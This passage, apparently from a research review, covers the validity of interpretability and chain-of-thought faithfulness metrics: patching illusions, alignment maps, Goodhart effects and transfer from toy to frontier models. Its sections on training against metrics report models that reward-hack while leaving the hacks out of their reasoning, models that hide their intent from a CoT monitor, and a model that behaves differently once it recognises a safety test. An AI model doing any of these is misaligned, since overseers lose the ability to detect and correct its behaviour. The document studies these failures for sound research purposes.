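We now run the network on 1 and patch the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, using its value from a run on 5. The patch sets h₁ + h₂ to 5 but leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output, but here h₃ is still 1, and the patch changed the output through h₂, a route the network never normally uses.

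Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They searched one layer for the direction whose patch most shifted the model towards the wrong name. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Yet patching the entire layer made the preference 8% stronger, which is hard to explain if the layer normally passes on the relevant information. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, its effect fell to 13.5%.

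They don't reject patching in general. In the main channel through which layers pass information to each other, the same search found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the same check. The location was also consistent with an earlier analysis of how the model does the task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about the geometry of a network's activations that interpretability methods should discover. They also argue that the check rejects genuine directions. In the copying network, for example, they calculate that keeping only the part of the h₃ direction that can affect the output gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

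That number depends on using the remaining part of the direction at its own length, which is shorter than the original. Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. But rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, because the output depends on only one direction in this network. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one here. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, since a change of coordinates can swap the two directions. They argue that this wouldn't work in a real model, where the change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components.

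The two teams also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. The patch that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Wu, Geiger and colleagues consider this a failure to find any structure, and report success rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

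Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the direction is a faithful explanation. The direction does show what the model *could* do when researchers change its activations. But a faithful explanation has to describe how the model normally chooses "Mary", and the result for the whole layer is strong evidence that the direction doesn't. Researchers who patch a direction should therefore at least compare the result with patching the whole component.

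### Fitting any algorithm to any model

Researchers sometimes make the more ambitious claim that a model follows a particular algorithm. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might find the order in which the names appear, then use that order to choose a name. To test this, researchers train an alignment map, a function that translates the model's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They then replace a variable's value with its value from another sentence, in both the algorithm and the model. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the algorithm and the model still give the same answer.

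Wu, Geiger and colleagues write that if this score is 100%, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that such a result can be meaningless if the map can be as complicated as researchers like. They prove that a perfect map always exists between a network and any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

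- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
- Every layer could lead to any output, given suitable activations.
- The algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from a layer, compute the algorithm's step itself, and then set activations that make the later layers produce the required answer. Researchers then attribute to the network a step that the map computed.

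In experiments, complicated maps achieved near-perfect scores on the names task for untrained Pythia models with random weights, and fairly high scores for two small trained models that can't do the task. These scores came from examples that weren't used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised their training data.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists, but they note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, an algorithm that begins by copying part of the input scored only about 50% with every type of map. They attribute the low score to maps that were not powerful enough, but it shows that researchers can't yet fit every algorithm in practice.

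Most researchers also restrict themselves to linear maps, which can rotate activations but can't do complicated calculations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, and the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. We would expect this from a score that measures something the model has learned. But the restriction is justified only if the model represents the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not represented that way. A linear map may therefore miss a real mechanism, and a more flexible map may supply a mechanism that the model lacks. Researchers can detect the second error by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, because a map that scores just as well on the untrained copy is not detecting anything the model learned.

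## What happens when a metric becomes a training target?

Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps got near-perfect scores even on networks with random weights, because the researchers had trained the maps to raise that score. Other metrics can fail in the same way. Even a metric that ranks existing explanation methods correctly may overrate a method trained to score well on it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target.

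Suppose a metric is the sum of an explanation's faithfulness and some irrelevant property. Existing methods vary more in faithfulness (standard deviation 2) than in the irrelevant property (standard deviation 1), because nobody has tried to change the irrelevant property. R²trial is then 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8, which would count as high in medicine.

- If researchers pick the existing method with the highest score, about 80% of its advantage over the average method is real, assuming both parts follow a bell curve.
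- If they train a new method to raise its score by 3, a gain in either part earns the same reward. If the irrelevant property is easier to change, all 3 points may come from it, and the new method is no more faithful than the old ones.

If the metric is like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, training on it is a new class of treatment, so the metric's good record with older classes is weak evidence that it will stay reliable. Drug developers also pursued torcetrapib because it raised HDL, but they couldn't adjust the molecule millions of times, each time in whichever direction raised HDL most. Training a neural network on a metric is a search of roughly that kind.

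### Raising a deletion score without changing the explanation

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates comprehensiveness with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." If the model is 70% confident that the review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the score is the difference, 0.3.

They raised the comprehensiveness score by adding a detector to the model. The detector learns to recognise whether a text is intact, contains only the highlighted words, or has had those words removed. The original model still handles intact text. When the highlighted words are missing, the system sets its confidence in the original answer to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for this review.

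The table shows average comprehensiveness on a set of film reviews. The first three rows are established ways of choosing which words to highlight.

| Highlighted words | Original model | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The system's predictions on the intact reviews stayed the same, and so did the explanations. Yet random highlights scored far better on comprehensiveness with the detector than any real method did without it. The detector changed the surrogate, comprehensiveness, but not the endpoint, which is whether the highlighted words are the ones the model relies on when it reads an ordinary review.

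The new system's confidence collapses when the highlighted words are removed, but it reacts that way only to damaged text, which users would rarely submit. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the system needs those words for intact text.

Hsia and colleagues also found that simple encoding schemes achieved the best possible scores on EVAL-X, a metric another team had designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. Such an explanation might highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

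Optimising for the metric did less damage in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which searched for the highest-scoring explanation of each input without changing the model. The paper then compared these explanations with six other sets, one of them random, on four metrics that the search had not targeted. The optimised explanations ranked first on one metric, third on two and fifth on the fourth. The paper considers the fourth metric flawed because random explanations ranked first on it.

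This is some evidence that the search found words that mattered to the model and did not just exploit one formula. However, all four metrics rest on the same principle as the target, that changing important words should change the output, so they may share its errors. The search also had fewer ways to inflate its score than Hsia and colleagues did, because it couldn't alter how the model responds to damaged text.

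### Training models to pass tests of their reasoning

Written reasoning is more exposed to this problem because the model writes the explanation itself, so training can change both the model and the explanation. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* reports FaithMATE, an experiment that trained models to do better on one test of their reasoning and checked whether they also improved on other tests.

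The team used three small open models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about science and one about logic. They trained the models on five tests, one at a time. Four tests came from Lanham and colleagues and tamper with the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. The fifth trains the model to forget the knowledge in one step of its reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes.

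For each question, the team took these steps:

1. Sample 40 pieces of reasoning from the model.
2. Score each one on the chosen test.
3. Train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring piece or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Measure the trained model on all the tests, including a sixth that the team never trained on because it was too slow.

Training to prefer the best reasoning improved the chosen test in 29 of 30 cases, and imitation improved it in 26 of 30. Gains carried over less reliably to other tests: when the team trained on one form of tampering, the other three improved in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. We would expect about 36 in each set if training had no consistent effect on the other tests. All these counts include any increase, however small.

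The clearest conflict was between the mistake test and the paraphrasing test. Training on the mistake test lowered the paraphrasing score in all six science runs but only two of the six logic runs. The team's explanation is that a model passes the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same when the wording changes, but passes the other three tests if its answer changes when the reasoning is damaged. Training a model to react to damage may also make it react to harmless rewording.

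A follow-up on Llama3.1-8B produced much larger gains. The team combined the weight changes from two models, one trained on the truncation test and the other on the filler test. On the science questions, the truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38 and the mistake score from 0.10 to 0.23. But the paraphrasing score, which should be close to zero, moved further from it, from −0.022 to −0.040. A developer who looked only at the first three scores would think the reasoning had become much more faithful, but the results would also fit a model whose answer had become easier to sway with any change to the text.

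The forgetting test was a better target. Training on it improved the other tests in 47 of 55 cases, while training on the tampering tests improved the forgetting test in 40 of 48. However, the forgetting test takes about 20 minutes per example, compared with a twentieth of a second for truncation.

All six tests are surrogates, and one of the team's examples shows why better scores on them are hard to interpret. When asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B chose "a spa trip" both before and after training. Before training, it wrote that a spa mainly offers beauty services or stress relief, which might not improve general health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which is good for health. The second explanation supports the answer better, but the model could have chosen the answer before writing either explanation.

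The optimisation was also mild. The average gain across all tests was 0.02 or less, on scales with a maximum of 1. Most of the tests were too slow for reinforcement learning, which would have scored new reasoning throughout training, so the team trained on reasoning collected in advance. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which proves that some faithfulness metrics can be gamed, warns about training on a faithfulness metric together with other goals. If human approval is one of those goals, a model might learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would object to its real reasons.

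### Google's accidental penalty

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring solutions, so the model may learn shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers have a chance to catch this when the model writes "I'll just make the test pass" in its reasoning.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

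- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- characteristics of the solutions that are associated with hacking increased by 26%
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The surrogate is the frequency of hacking terms, which the penalty pushed down. The first endpoint is how often the model hacks, which the 26% figure measures indirectly. The second is faithfulness, or at least whether the reasoning mentions a hack, which the share of unmentioned hacks measures. The surrogate improved while both endpoints apparently got worse. At the start of training, the model mentioned nearly 89% of its hacks, so reasoning without hacking terms would have been a fairly good sign that it had not hacked.

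These figures don't establish how many hacks there were, so the 61% drop in hacking terms need not mean that openly discussed hacks fell by as much. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, 11 times silently and 89 times openly. If open hacks fell by 61%, to about 35, and made up 63.6% of hacks at the end, the total would have fallen by nearly half. If the total instead rose by 26%, to 126, then 46 hacks would be silent and 80 open, so open hacks would have fallen by only about 10%. Then most of the drop in hacking terms must have come from the model using fewer of them per hack, or using them less in other reasoning.

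The cause is also only partly clear. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in hacking terms. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because models can learn more hacks as training continues without such a penalty. And if Google identified mentions by vocabulary, it would have missed them in a model that had learned to describe its hacks in other words.

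### Should developers train on a metric?

The usual advice is to keep some metrics out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the technique they use to find out how it is thinking. If they train on the technique, he argues, the model learns to defeat it, and they lose it when they most need it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They call the ability to monitor written reasoning fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

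An OpenAI experiment from 2025, described in *CoT Monitoring*, partly supports each side. Including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward helped under light optimisation, but with enough optimisation the model learned to hide its intent.

Training on a metric could still be worthwhile if it makes faithful reasoning more common, even though the metric becomes less informative. Both effects enter into Bayes' rule, where odds are the number of faithful models for each unfaithful one:

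odds after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | unfaithful)

Suppose that without training on the metric, 20% of training runs produce a model with faithful reasoning, so the odds of faithfulness are 0.25. The test passes 90% of faithful models and 10% of unfaithful ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 9, to 2.25, so a model that passes has a 69% chance of being faithful. Only 26% of models pass, so a developer who keeps training models until one passes will need about four runs on average.

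Now suppose that training on the metric makes every model pass and raises the share with faithful reasoning to 75%. The metric can no longer distinguish faithful models from unfaithful ones, but the developer is better off because a single run has a 75% chance of producing a faithful model. If training raised the share only to 50%, the developer would have done better to leave the metric out of training and discard the models that failed it.

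This argument is correct but incomplete. The cost of discarding runs matters when each one is very expensive, but a developer also has to know whether the share rose to 75% or 50%. The metric can't distinguish these cases because every model passes in both. Doing so requires another measure that is known to track faithfulness and was left out of training, so training on one metric makes it more important to keep others in reserve. Developers could also use a reserved metric on small, disposable runs to learn which training methods produce faithful reasoning. This still selects for the metric, but choosing among a few methods puts much less optimization pressure on it than training does.

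Leaving a test of reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it, because the rest of the reward might still put indirect pressure on it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised models in toy environments for mentioning in their final output that they had used a form of cheating to complete a task, and the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewards can favour motivated reasoning even when they don't directly evaluate reasoning.

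### Testing the metric under optimisation

A study validating a metric for use as a training target has to include methods optimised for that metric. In the earlier example of three trials, the treatment's effects on S were 1, 2 and 3 and its effects on Y were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so R²trial was 1. If a fourth method, trained on the metric, raises S by 6 and leaves Y unchanged, the correlation between the effects falls from 1 to −0.48. A validation study limited to the first three trials would have missed this.

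On a ground-truth model, researchers could train an explanation method to raise the metric, increase the training pressure in stages, and measure at each stage whether faithfulness still improves. This has partly been done with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reduce reconstruction error. In Matching Pursuit autoencoders, that error can fall while feature recovery gets worse.

It is harder to test what happens when developers train the *model* on a metric. Training could change the mechanism that researchers built in, so they would no longer know the right explanation. They would have to keep enforcing the mechanism during training, as Gupta and colleagues did when they built the InterpBench models, or add something whose effect they know, like Hsia and colleagues' detector.

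If a metric passes a test as a training target, the result covers only the optimisation that researchers tried. OpenAI's monitor would have looked like a safe target if the researchers had stopped at light optimisation, so the test should apply at least as much optimisation pressure as developers plan to use. A metric that fails may still be useful for comparing methods that nobody has optimised to score well on it.

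## Does validity shown on toy models carry over to frontier models?

A metric that passes every test on a ground-truth model, including heavy optimisation, may still fail on a different model. Frontier models are much larger than the ground-truth ones, and they learned their mechanisms from data instead of having researchers build them in. Relying on the metric there assumes that its relationship with faithfulness carries over, which statisticians call transport. In medicine, transport has failed between settings that are much more alike. Delayed progression predicted survival well in older trials of colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

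Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them could widen as models get larger.

### What has to stay the same

Researchers can calculate most metrics on a model of any size if they have access to its internals, but this doesn't make the metric valid there. Suppose they compare an old and a new circuit-finding method on many ground-truth models and find that, on average:

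gain in faithfulness = 0.5 × gain in score

On a frontier model, the new method raises the score by 0.2, so the researchers predict that faithfulness will rise by 0.10. But suppose the new method also overlooks backup mechanisms, which the ground-truth models didn't have. If this lowers faithfulness by 0.15 without changing the score, the true effect is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the new explanations are less faithful even though the researchers calculated the score correctly.

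To predict a change in faithfulness from a change in the score, researchers need several things to carry over:

- how much faithfulness improves for each unit of improvement in the score
- any effect on faithfulness that the score misses, such as the −0.15 above
- how widely individual comparisons scatter around the average relationship
- what "faithfulness" means for the explanation in question.

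If every explanation scores 0.1 lower on a large model than on a toy model, comparisons between methods are unaffected. But a fixed pass mark, such as a circuit score of 0.9, is reliable on the large model only if the scores stay at the same level.

Even the size of a meaningful difference can vary between models. For spurious correlation removal (SCR) with 500 features removed, Chanin calculated that two scores on one Gemma-2-2B SAE must differ by 0.086 to be reliably different. The same formula gives about 0.24 for an SAE on GPT-2 small and 0.03 for one on Llama-3.1-8B, because the score was much noisier on the GPT-2 small SAE than on the Llama one.

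### How scale can change the relationship

Larger models probably represent more concepts than toy models, and those concepts may overlap more or occur at different rates. These differences can affect whether a metric is valid. In Matching Pursuit SAEs, more overlap between synthetic features was enough to make reconstruction error fall while feature recovery got worse.

Larger models may also have redundant mechanisms. Suppose researchers score an explanation by how much the output changes when they disable the component it identifies. The right explanation scores well in a small model with a single mechanism, but it may score badly in a larger model if a backup takes over when the main component fails. Makou and colleagues' looser circuit test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, hid far more missing connections in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest.

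Researchers can also learn little from a score they validated in one setting if SAEs all score about the same in another. On synthetic data, almost every SAE got a near-perfect score on sparse probing with 16 features. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the causal editing scores of trained and partly random SAEs were all about the same as the score of an edit that did nothing.

Finally, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in safety tests when researchers suppressed a direction associated with recognising them. A toy transformer that performs one small task can't reveal this problem. Capability could also distort tests that insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning. A stronger model might notice and correct the mistake, leaving its answer unchanged. The metric would then wrongly suggest that the model had ignored its reasoning.

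Zaman and Srivastava provide some of the most direct evidence on model size. They found that as models grew, metrics became better at picking the faithful explanation on some tasks and worse on others. Even within one model family, validating a metric on their smallest model would not have reliably predicted how well it worked on the largest.

### Altering the synthetic model

Researchers can test whether a metric's validity carries over with fewer resources by changing a synthetic model and checking whether the metric still works. Chanin did this with three variants of the standard 16,384-feature model: one in which the strengths of active features varied more, one in which features were active half as often, and one in which they were active one and a half times as often. Chanin trained five new SAEs on each variant, at different sparsity levels, and compared their metric scores with their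 mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones.

| Synthetic model | SCR, 10 features | Sparse probing, 16 features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| More variable strengths | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features active half as often | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features active 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | +1.00 |

A developer who validated SCR on the variant with more variable strengths would have judged it an excellent guide, but it was useless on the variant with more active features. These changes were mild, and a frontier model probably differs much more from any of these synthetic models.

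Sparse probing did better, except on one variant, where the correlation was zero. Chanin attributes this to the way MCC rises and falls with sparsity on that variant, and doesn't consider it a failure of the metric. But a developer who used sparse probing to choose a sparsity level would have been misled.

These correlations are very uncertain, because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. Chanin argues that noise in the tasks can't explain SCR's change from +0.90 to −0.10 and reports that the rankings were stable within each variant. This is reasonable evidence that the ranking of these particular SAEs changed, but weaker evidence about SAEs in general, since three random samples of five could easily span a range this wide even if the true correlation were about 0.5 in every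 variant.

The variants also affected what a good sparse probing score meant. On the standard model, scores for features that the SAEs had no room to learn were only weakly related to MCC (+0.23). The correlation rose to +0.67 with more variable strengths and +0.73 with more active features. Chanin's explanation is that a classifier can detect a frequent feature indirectly, through learned features that tend to accompany it. An SAE might therefore score high on such a model without having a feature for the concept.

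### Does the synthetic model resemble a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results from their benchmark do transfer, because it reproduces several patterns seen in language models. In both, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but otherwise perform well, while Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse. Two popular designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, perform almost equally well. Ordinary classifiers detect concepts better than SAE features do. When an SAE can use more features at once, its features miss fewer occurrences of a concept but raise more false alarms.

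The match makes the synthetic model more credible than one that failed to reproduce these patterns. The match is also fairly robust, since the overall pattern for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs persisted when the team changed how strongly features were correlated, how often they were active, how much their strengths varied and how deep their hierarchies were.

But these patterns are all observable in a language model. Researchers can't observe the features the model really uses, and a metric's relationship to those features is what has to carry over. Two synthetic models could reproduce the same patterns and still differ in that relationship. Matryoshka SAEs might score well on sparse probing in one model because they find the true features, and in the other because they find useful blends of them.

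The team acknowledges that nobody knows the right settings for a realistic synthetic model, including the number of features and how much they overlap. They estimate that the overlap in their standard model is similar to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but the actual number of features is unknown. They may also have missed important properties of language models.

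The choice of settings can affect which definition of success matters. Making feature strengths more variable improved MCC for every SAE design but worsened F1, which measures whether features are active at the right times. Standard SAEs, an older design, then had the best MCC. A metric that tracked MCC perfectly would therefore have shown an improvement even though F1 got worse.

### What does failing an easy test prove?

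Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test". The synthetic data exactly satisfy the assumption behind SAEs, that concepts are directions. They argue that a design that can't find the features in these data is very unlikely to succeed in a real language model. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence, because a real model may present difficulties that the synthetic data lack.

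This is a strong argument about SAE designs. Even the best designs recover the synthetic features imperfectly, so the common defence that concepts aren't really directions can't fully explain why SAEs fail on language models.

Applying the argument to metrics requires the further assumption that a metric that works on frontier models would also work on toy models. This can be false if the toy model lacks something the metric needs. Automated interpretability scores are the extreme case, because they can't work on meaningless invented features, but this failure doesn't show that they are bad metrics.

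A milder version of the problem could affect SCR. On language models, SCR tests broad concepts such as gender and profession. The synthetic version uses single invented features or combinations of two, and the two concepts in each test must occur together often enough to train a biased classifier. Chanin found only 9 to 12 suitable pairs for each set of tasks. Some of SCR's poor results could come from adapting it to synthetic data.

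An example with invented numbers shows how much the objection matters. Suppose half of all metrics are valid on frontier models. If 90% of the valid metrics and 60% of the invalid ones pass the toy test, a metric that passes has a 60% chance of being valid and one that fails has a 20% chance, so failure is much more informative than success. But if the toy is so unrealistic that only 70% of valid metrics pass, a metric that fails still has a 43% chance of being valid, and the test provides very little information.

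A failure is more convincing if it recurs in different settings and has a cause that should also exist in large models. SCR's failure recurs. It ranked SAEs badly on some synthetic models, and SCR scores also fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, where the concepts were real. Matching Pursuit SAEs also do poorly on most tests in language models, and the cause of their failure, overlapping features, probably exists there too.

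The evidence against targeted probe perturbation (TPP) is less consistent. Its correlation with MCC was +0.18 on the standard synthetic model but between +0.65 and +0.77 on the three variants. These figures include three deliberately damaged SAEs and one perfect SAE. All four should be easy to rank, and they make up four of the nine SAEs for each variant but only four of the 39 for the standard model, so the mix of SAEs may explain some of the difference. Still, testing TPP on a single synthetic model could have led to very different conclusions depending on the model chosen.

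### Do findings carry over between language models?

Another approach is to compare language models with each other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- It performs the same function.
- It develops at a similar point in training.
- It sits in a similar position, such as the middle layers.
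- It interacts with other components in the same way.
- It occupies a similar region of the model's weights or activations.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other kinds of correspondence make the case stronger.

Trott tried out the framework on attention heads, the components that move information between words in a transformer. Some heads attend mostly to the token just before the current one. Trott looked for this pattern in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with different random starting weights. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on short stories and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

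The pattern usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, for instance, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

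This is good evidence that some simple patterns develop regularly as models grow. The correlations between models of different sizes averaged 0.95, but any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will be strongly correlated. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most important kind of correspondence. And attending to the previous word is useful to almost any language model, so this pattern is among the most likely to recur.

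The positional result is a reason for caution about metrics that researchers calculate one layer at a time, as they do for most SAEs. Validating a metric on one layer of one model doesn't show at which layer of another model the same relationship should hold.

### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of many widely used models, so they may study an open model and hope that its explanations also apply to a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this with 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. (Their "surrogate" is a stand-in model, not a surrogate endpoint.)

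Their main dataset consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no", then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much this preference changed. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line relationship with the other's explains.

The median r² was 0.72 for the models' preferences, 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of removing single words. The paper concludes that models often give the same answer for different reasons.

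Part of the contrast comes from pooling questions with different right answers. Suppose two models average +3 on questions whose answer is "yes" and −3 on those whose answer is "no", with unrelated random variation around those averages (standard deviation 2). Their preferences have an r² of 0.48, even though the models agree on nothing except the answer. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by right answer, the gap mostly disappeared:

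| Questions | Preferences (r²) | Effects of removing sentences (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Right answer is "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Right answer is "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The evidence that models agree more on answers than on reasons is weak. The more practical finding still holds, which is that one model's explanation accounts for less than half of the variation in another's (r² of about 0.45). Repeated measurements agreed closely (r² of at least 0.91), so measurement noise isn't the main reason.

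Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how removing sentences affected another model. A researcher who chose a measure for its stability across models would therefore have picked attention, even though it was almost useless for predicting which sentences mattered.

Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, was a better stand-in for GPT-4o on some questions than on others. In the third of questions where one passage sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question worked 63% of the time in that same third, so Qwen improved on this simple method by 19 percentage points. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not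 help to identify the questions where it was a better stand-in.

The study covers older models and questions with a small set of possible answers. It also tests whether explanations carry over, not whether a metric's validity does. If explanations often fail to carry over, researchers have to explain each important model directly, which makes them depend even more on metrics whose validity they can't check on those models.

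### Reasoning that models don't write down

Scale can also affect metrics for written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. They measured faithfulness by how often a model's answer changed when it had to respond without reasoning.

How often a model's answer changes when it reasons first depends partly on how easy the questions are. Suppose a large model gets 90% of questions right without reasoning and 95% with it. It must be right both times on at least 85% of questions, so its answer can change on at most 15%, however faithful the reasoning is. If a smaller model improves from 40% to 60%, its answer must change on at least 20%. The smaller model would always look more faithful by this metric, even if both models described their reasoning equally well. Wang, Wang and colleagues removed internal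 features instead and generally found greater faithfulness in larger models, so the apparent effect of scale can depend on the metric.

The models of 2023 are now far behind the frontier. One of the best reasons to trust written reasoning is that when a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the text has to contain at least some of the work. Greater capability could weaken this reason, because if a model can solve the same problem without writing out the steps, the text may contain none of the work. This wouldn't prove that the model leaves out important reasoning in practice, but validation results from less capable models might no longer apply.

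For example, suppose 10% of a model's solutions are hacks, and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. If the reasoning mentions 90% of hacks, a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has about a 1% chance of being a hack. If a later model's reasoning mentions only 50% of hacks, that chance rises to about 5%, so a clean result on the same test is much weaker evidence.

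### How large a shift would reverse the conclusion?

Since the relationship between a metric and faithfulness will probably change somewhat, researchers could ask how much it would have to change before a method that looks better is actually worse. Hsiao and colleagues do this for medical surrogates by altering the curves that relate the surrogate S to the outcome Y. The effects on Y that the altered curves predict yield three measures:

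- The **resilience probability** is the share of predicted effects that are harmful. Despite the name, a low value is reassuring.
- The **resilience bound** is a low percentile of the predicted effects. With the 10th percentile, 90% of predictions are above the bound.
- The **resilience set** contains all the sizes and shapes of shift for which the bound stays at or above zero.

Two HIV trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment illustrate the method. The earlier trial, with 830 patients, measured both the number of CD4 immune cells (S) and the amount of virus in the blood (Y). The later trial had 352 patients, and the analysis used only their CD4 counts. With one choice of settings, the resilience probability was 1.4% and the bound was 0.41, so harm seemed unlikely.

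The result depends on two settings, which control how far the curves can move and how gradually the shift varies with S. A gradual shift is more dangerous because it moves the whole curve in one direction, while the upward and downward errors from a shift that changes direction often will mostly cancel out in the average. With larger values for both settings, the same HIV data no longer ruled out harm. We can't tell from a single earlier study which values are realistic.

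For an interpretability metric, the earlier study would use ground-truth models, and the new study would use a frontier model, where researchers can measure only the score. Suppose the original curves predict that a new method improves faithfulness by 0.10, and the altered predictions follow a bell curve around that value.

| Standard deviation of predictions | Resilience probability | Resilience bound (10th percentile) |
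|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | +0.04 |
| 0.15 | 25% | −0.09 |

In this example, the bound reaches zero at a standard deviation of about 0.08. Researchers would then have to argue that moving from the toy model to the frontier model is unlikely to produce larger shifts.

They would also need scores and true faithfulness for many explanations from each method. This is feasible for SAE features and attributions but harder for circuits, because each method yields only one circuit per task. The frontier model's scores should fall within the range seen on the ground-truth models, because the original curves don't cover scores outside it.

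With several earlier studies, researchers can estimate how much the curves vary instead of choosing a value. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) does this by fitting all the studies together. In simulations, its estimates with flexible curves were usually close to the true risk, but in one case a straight-line model estimated the risk at 84% when it was actually 8%.

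Their real example, which uses data from a schizophrenia trial, is less reassuring. They treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and asked whether a short symptom questionnaire could replace a longer one. They set aside one psychiatrist whose patients showed the surrogate paradox and another whose patients didn't, then estimated the risk of the paradox for each using data from 26 other psychiatrists. The estimated risk was correctly higher for the first, at 15% versus 2%, but the standard errors were 34.5 and 30.8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

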